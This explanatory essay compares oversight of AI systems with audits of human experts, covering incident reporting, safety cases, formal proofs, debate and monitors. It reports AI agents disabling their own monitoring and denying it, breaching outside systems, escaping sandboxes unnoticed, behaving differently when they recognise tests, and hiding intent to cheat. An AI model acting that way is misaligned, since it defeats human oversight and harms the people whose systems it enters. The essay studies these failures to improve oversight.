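By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, models that carry out tasks such as using other software. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). On 20 October the company described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*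 (October 2026).

OpenAI's practice is closer to Ernest Codman's than to a hospital conference, and readers must again trust the publisher that the list is complete. Like any finding rate, the number of cases is weak evidence of how safe the company is, because a developer that publishes none may be hiding the most.

News of an AI incident can take months to reach those affected. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

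California gives developers 15 days to report what the law calls a critical safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours. Both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the Illinois bill, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A breach like the one in Australia would probably not have qualified, unless the agent had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control, even if no one was hurt, but the developer would still ordinarily report to American officials, not to the foreign government whose system its agent had entered.

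The narrower definition leaves out near misses, which Brundage and colleagues describe as frequent early warnings in aviation. A developer might reasonably object that reporting every odd action by an agent would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. An independent count, like the hospital registers of complications, would partly solve this problem.

An outside auditor could draw a random sample of agents' activity logs, count the incidents and compare them with the company's own list, much as Massachusetts General Hospital checked its conference. The auditor would have to choose the sample and know that the logs were complete, because an agent that can switch off monitoring can leave gaps in them.

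Employees are another source of information. California protects staff at frontier developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to let them report anonymously within the company. Amendments to New York's law removed its whistleblower protections, as Cooley notes.

### Internal audit and safety cases

Some checks have to take place inside a company, because outsiders see too little and arrive too late. Internal auditors work for the organisation but report to its board, so the managers whose work they examine do not control their findings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into audits of a model's behaviour, of the technical systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), and of the decisions of the people in charge, including who can stop a release and who can overrule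 them.

In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was examining the last of these across a whole company. Outside evaluators mostly tested particular models for particular dangers. Under the EU code, a developer's board or an equivalent body should receive assurance that the company is managing its risks properly, but the company can choose who provides it.

An AI company could overrule its internal auditor, as Arthur Andersen overruled its internal standards group on Enron. The risk is greater at a young company whose founders sit on the board. Having the auditor report directly to independent directors would help, but only if they were willing to delay a product. The auditor's report would also be more useful to outsiders if a regulator could read it.

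OpenAI has introduced a more formal check called a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers already write safety cases in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release.

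A safety case can expose a weak assumption. A developer might claim in one that a model cannot leave its test environment because it has no internet access, and a reviewer could ask how anyone knows that the connection is closed. A similar question might have caught the Castle Bravo error.

Whoever reviews a safety case, like a journal referee, reads a finished argument and may never see the omitted experiments. Some of the evidence may come from tests that the model recognised as tests. A reviewer who can run new experiments and read the raw results provides a stronger check, especially if someone other than the project's leader chose them. Outside researchers have begun to test developers' internal monitoring and have found gaps in it.

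### Few companies and rare disasters

Only a handful of companies are likely to meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold for continuing assessment. A verifier with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. Assigning verifiers at random would help less than it did in Gujarat, because the same few verifiers and developers would be paired repeatedly.

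A small industry is easier for a government to inspect directly. The PCAOB can examine only a small share of the largest firms' audits, but a public inspector with five AI developers to oversee could keep staff at all of them. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies tend to take a larger part in auditing where the risks are severe and a few firms dominate the market, as in nuclear power. Inspectors who spend years at one company may grow too sympathetic to it, but the government can rotate them.

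The risk of rare disasters is harder to measure. Statisticians could compare the death rate at Bristol with those at other hospitals because there were enough operations to count. But suppose five AI developers operate for ten years without a catastrophe. If each had a 5.8% chance of causing one each year, there would still be a 5% chance of such a clean record (0.942⁵⁰). So at the usual 95% confidence, the record could not rule out a yearly risk of nearly 6% per company. It would be even weaker evidence about the next model, which might be far more capable than earlier ones.

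Overseers will have to measure something more common than catastrophes. They could count near misses, repeat a sample of the developer's safety tests, or insert known misbehaviour into agents' logs to see how much of it the company's monitors catch. These measures cannot establish how likely a catastrophe is, but they can show that a safeguard is failing before the failure causes serious harm. The weapons laboratories do something similar when they test individual components of a warhead they can no longer explode.

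### Standards, secrecy and speed

PCAOB inspectors compare an audit with written standards, and still argue with firms about the results. AI verifiers would have much less guidance. The FRONTIER Act's test is whether a developer has reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. Two honest experts could reach very different answers. The NeurIPS committees often disagreed even though they were judging existing work, while AI verifiers would have to judge the risk of disasters that might never happen.

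This makes the choice of verifier more important. A developer that can pick from several licensed verifiers, each with its own methods, can in effect pick its own standard without anyone being dishonest. Competition may improve the methods, as Fathom hopes, but it may also reward the verifier whose methods suit developers best. Reports would be easier to compare if verifiers stated separately what they had observed and how they weighed it. Officials could then ask a second verifier to judge the same observations.

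Secrecy is less of an obstacle to oversight than developers might suggest. Rival weapons laboratories review each other's most secret designs, and the Illinois bill would let developers require auditors to read documents on site and restrict their notes. It is harder to ensure that the public learns what the auditors found. Under the Illinois bill, the developer would publish the auditor's report and decide what to redact, although it would have to explain the redactions. A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) would have the verifier publish its own summary, check whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and look for public statements by the developer that contradict the verifier's findings.

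AI models change much faster than most of what auditors examine. Gomez and colleagues estimate that major releases come roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. The PCAOB took until August 2026 to publish all its reports on the largest firms' 2025 inspections. With a similar delay, the public would often be reading about a model the developer had already replaced.

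A company's models change faster than its rules about who may approve a release or see the model weights. Inspectors could therefore review the rules once a year and test each important model before staff or customers use it. The FRONTIER Act would require a verifier to report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. The verifier would need continuing access to the developer's systems to reach that conclusion promptly, and most evaluators did not have such access at the end of 2025.

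## What do they imply for AI systems that know more than their overseers?

People can rely on an AI system that knows more than they do if they have a simple and trustworthy way to check its answers. Mathematics now has one. In 2026, AI systems wrote proofs tens of millions of lines long, and a computer program checked every step. Most other work has no such check, so overseers have to ask human experts or other AI systems for an opinion. AI checkers tend to make the same mistakes as the systems they check. But overseers can also run the same AI system thousands of times and examine its internal workings, which nobody could do with a surgeon or an auditor.

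### From referees to proof checkers

In 1611 the astronomer Johannes Kepler stated that no arrangement of equal-sized balls can fill more than about 74% of space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved this in 1998, using a long written argument and three large sets of computer calculations. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), a journal's referees tested many of the proof's claims, found them essentially correct and became strongly convinced that the approach worked. But they could not reliably check every step, and the full proof appeared in 2006 without their complete certification.

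By then Hales had started a project to produce a formal proof. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) explains that every logical step in a formal proof is checked, back to the axioms of mathematics. Mathematicians write the proof for a program called a proof assistant. Each step must pass a check by a small core of the program, the kernel, so a mistake elsewhere in the program should not let a false theorem through. In HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales's team mainly used, the kernel is a few hundred lines long and uses ten rules of inference and three axioms. A reader who trusts the kernel does not have to trust the proof's author, or even follow the proof.

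The project took about 12 years, and the paper announcing its completion has 22 authors. They corrected hundreds of small errors in the original text and one significant error in its most difficult part. They also rewrote the argument to suit the computer, so they could not vouch for the original version.

AI has made this kind of checking much faster. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993, several mathematicians spent two months checking it before one of them asked a question that exposed a critical gap, which took Wiles a year to repair. In 2026 dozens of copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of the theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. The proof assistant Lean checked all 13 million lines of the proof, which includes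 29,500 intermediate theorems.

The company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that its staff and dozens of AI agents produced a formal version in 24 days. Most of the mistakes they found in the published work were minor, such as misprints, but the formal version departed from it in 34 noteworthy places. The most substantial departure concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument and had to prove the result another way (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*).

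### What a proof checker cannot judge

Lean can establish that a proof is valid, but someone still has to check that it proves the right thing. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who had been leading an effort to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state the theorem but uses "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers". Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, but Lean still accepts it as well-formed.

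That mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but weaker than the one people wanted is more dangerous, because an AI system may well prove it. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Lean's standard library, which human experts check carefully. For the finite simple groups, the standard library lacks many of the necessary definitions, so Axiom's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Some of these describe the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general pattern, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. It would probably be impossible to prove that an incorrect list of groups was complete.

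A reader can also misunderstand what the computer has checked. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with such code, and for about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw checked code with a paper might easily assume so. Lean itself has also had a bug of the kind that can make it accept a false theorem.

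Running the check can take more computing power than an outsider has. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he declined to make any claim about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. He needed Anthropic's help to check the result, even though he did not have to take its word for it.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, shows how much human judgement can remain even when a computer can check a proof. In autumn 2026 OpenAI brought five physicists and mathematicians what it said was a formal proof that the theory exists as a consistent mathematical object. The written version ran to 1,147 pages (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). The five reviewed the proof as a committee. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills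 Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". The theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.

The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Checking the proof in Lean could not reveal this, because a proof's validity does not depend on who had the idea. Although OpenAI had chosen whom to approach, the committee published both criticisms. The committee also withheld the material while checking it, which caused a good deal of controversy. On 25 November it released the remaining material and said that a group like itself should not set the rules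 for such delays.

A valid proof may also teach experts little. The computer scientist Henry Yuen examined an AI proof that extended his own work on quantum information. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he called OpenAI's account of the reasoning "interesting but opaque". He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. An overseer can know whether a theorem is true without this understanding, but needs it to decide where else the method would work.

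Engineers have also used formal proof outside pure mathematics. Hales and colleagues mention a verified operating-system kernel and a verified compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. In both cases, people could state precisely what the software was supposed to do. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes medical advice good or an AI model safe, so a computer cannot check a proof of either.

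### Judging research without a right answer

AI systems have done much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would score 50%. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

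With only 92 pairs, a model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The best model may have done hardly better than guessing, and the newer models may be no worse than the older ones. But there is no sign that models' judgement of proposals has improved along with their mathematics. This may be because developers can train a model on millions of problems with known answers, while nobody knows for years whether a research proposal was good.

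The experts' choices may also be wrong. If people match them only 77% of the time, experts often disagree, as the committees at NeurIPS did about papers. A model that knew better than the experts would also score badly on this test. An overseer could find out whether a model knew better only by funding some of the proposals it preferred and waiting for the results.

### AI systems that check each other

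People cannot check all the work that AI produces, so developers use AI to check AI. This works best if the checker makes different mistakes from the model it checks. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

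*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025), found a similar pattern using a measure that adjusts for accuracy, since two models that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Models also gave higher marks to models that resembled them. A checker bought from a rival company is therefore less independent than it might seem, and may become less so with each generation of models. Both studies used older models, so the exact figures may have changed.

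#### Debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way for a judge to supervise systems that know more than the judge. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers. If one makes a false claim, the other attacks it, and they narrow the dispute until they reach a point the judge can check directly. The proposal depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

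Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge answers to questions about a story they could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had read the story argued for different answers, compared with 74% when they heard from only one person, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without a debate, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

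In these experiments, the debaters knew more than the judge because they had the story and could quote from it. An AI system may instead know more because it reasons better, and then the judge has no text to check. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, tested both situations. Debate again beat a single adviser. It also beat the judge answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but on other tasks, such as mathematics and coding, the results of that comparison were mixed.

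*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. It expressed the gap in Elo points, which are used to rate chess players. At a gap of 400 Elo points, where the stronger player in a chess match would be expected to score about ten of every eleven game points, the weaker overseer succeeded in 52% of debates but only 10% of attempts to find deliberately inserted flaws in code. These were simplified games, so the percentages do not measure how often oversight fails in practice, but they suggest that a method that works for one kind of task may fail badly on another.

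Debate also fails when an honest debater can tell that a long argument is wrong but cannot find the faulty step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras (2025) proposed rules to address this problem and proved that an honest debater can win under them without much more computing power than its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities the debaters assign to each step, and real questions may not meet that condition.

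#### Teams

Companies also have several AI agents work on a task together, hoping they will catch one another's errors. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan and colleagues, November 2026) studied why such teams can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. This differs from a shared blind spot because an agent that passes a problem on has noticed it.

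Letting the agents talk in a group chat or criticise one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead did help, as did having the coordinating agent publish a safety specification. Like agent teams without a safety lead, many hospital conferences give nobody the job of following up an error. Naming a safety lead takes a developer almost no effort, but it will not help with an error that no agent in the team can recognise.

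#### Monitors

A monitor watches an AI agent while it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the monitor is usually another language model, which reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and can block an action before it does harm. The institute, a government research body that tests models before release, warned in May 2026 that this kind of oversight was likely to weaken. That warning, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, was based partly on 25 interviews with experts. By December the institute's tests indicated that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than it had expected.

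Written reasoning has been useful to overseers because models needed it to solve hard problems. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed at most problems that would take the student about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads the written reasoning will miss any steps the model no longer writes down.

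The institute also told models to try to break out of simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards switched off, escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor still caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. Monitoring is therefore still useful, but overseers cannot assume that a monitor will work as well on new models as it did on earlier ones.

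### Models that recognise a test

Planted errors and inspections reveal less when the people being tested know about them in advance, as happened when KPMG obtained the PCAOB's list of audits to be inspected. AI models now recognise many tests without any leak. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96% of cases.

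A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. But in the worst case it would misbehave only when it believed a task was real, and the test would be almost worthless. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the tasks it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 96% of the time, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of cases (0.04 × 0.05), a twenty-fifth of the true rate.

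Anthropic has tried to measure how often awareness of a test influences what its models do. The blogger cheema (2026) describes the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator uses tools that read a model's internal state to look for signs that it is treating a situation as a test, and a second model judges whether this shaped a real choice. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, the second model judged that it had in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the model's good results.

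Developers could partly check whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour by running the same scenario with and without those signs. They could also check a random sample of what the model does in real use, where such signs are less common.

A model can also wrongly believe it is in a test and do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake.

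In a separate incident in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people unconnected to a test that AISI was running. AISI then put the model through simulated copies of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

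Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model thought the situation wasn't real. Good behaviour deserves less weight if the model recognised that it was being tested. An overseer who follows both rules will sometimes judge a model too harshly when it would have behaved well in a real situation, but the opposite mistake could mean approving a dangerous model.

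### How AI experts differ from human experts

#### Exact copies

When a hospital asks a second surgeon for an opinion, the two surgeons have at least some differences in training and experience. Two copies of an AI model have none, so an overseer gains less from using one copy to check another. Because models generate words partly at random, copies sometimes give different answers, and a second copy can catch a slip. But it cannot be expected to catch a misconception, since both copies would share it.

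Suppose a model answers 10% of questions wrongly because of random slips and another 5% wrongly because it has misunderstood something. If three copies vote on each answer, the majority will be wrong on only about 3% of the questions open to slips (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), but all three copies will give the same wrong answer to the 5% they misunderstand. An overseer who takes unanimity as a sign of accuracy will be most confident about those answers.

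Copying also helps the overseer, because a fault found in one copy of an AI system is present in every copy. The developer can correct them all at once, whereas a hospital that retrains one surgeon has done nothing about the others. But until someone finds the fault, every customer is exposed to it.

#### Repeated runs

Testers can run an AI system through the same task many times under nearly identical conditions. This is probably their greatest advantage over people who oversee human experts, since nobody could ask a surgeon at Bristol to repeat the same operation on the same child. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of the 43 runs of AISI's test. If the runs were independent, the true rate for that task was probably between 11% and 35%. A single run would most likely have shown no sign of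 a problem.

Rare faults take many more runs to find. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs, 43 runs have only a 4% chance of revealing it, while 3,000 have a 95% chance. Testers can also change one detail at a time to find out what triggers the behaviour, as Järviniemi and colleagues did after the incident. These percentages apply only to situations that testers think to try, and if the model recognises the test, thousands of runs can be as misleading as one.

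#### Complete records

AI systems can leave a record of everything they write and do, which helps overseers find cases that nobody reported. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work and found three of the four cases. While collecting material for METR, the company discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, using an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no further cases as serious as the four.

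Anthropic could search its records more thoroughly than any medical board could read a surgeon's notes. But the records were its own and it used Claude to judge Claude, so self-interest and a shared blind spot could both have affected the result. An outside body could test the search by planting incidents in the records and checking how many the search finds.

#### Internal examination

Unlike an inspector checking an auditor for unconscious bias, researchers can look at an AI model's internal workings while it answers. This access helps the overseer, and will matter more if models write down less of their reasoning. In the audits Cheema describes, it could reveal that a model was treating a situation as a test without saying so.

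The method still provides weak evidence. Researchers have to interpret the patterns they find inside the model, and in Anthropic's audits another model made the final judgement. If that second model misinterprets the patterns, more audits will not reveal the mistake. Outsiders also cannot use the method unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

#### No career or licence to lose

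Fear of losing a licence or a job helps keep human experts honest. An AI system has no licence or career to lose, so its overseers lack this deterrent. But the system also lacks some of the usual reasons for sparing a colleague, because nobody can offer it a job and it does not depend on senior colleagues for promotion.

Developers can retrain a system that misbehaves, which is a more direct tool than punishment. But retraining can go wrong if it rewards the appearance of good behaviour. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but stopped revealing its intention. Similarly, if a regulator punished auditors only for incriminating emails, the auditors would probably stop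 writing the emails but continue the misconduct.

The companies that build and sell AI systems have money and reputations to lose, and their managers have careers to lose, so penalties can still work if they fall on the company. Penalties give a company a reason to look for faults in its systems, but also a reason to keep quiet about the faults it finds, unless someone else can search its records and repeat its tests.
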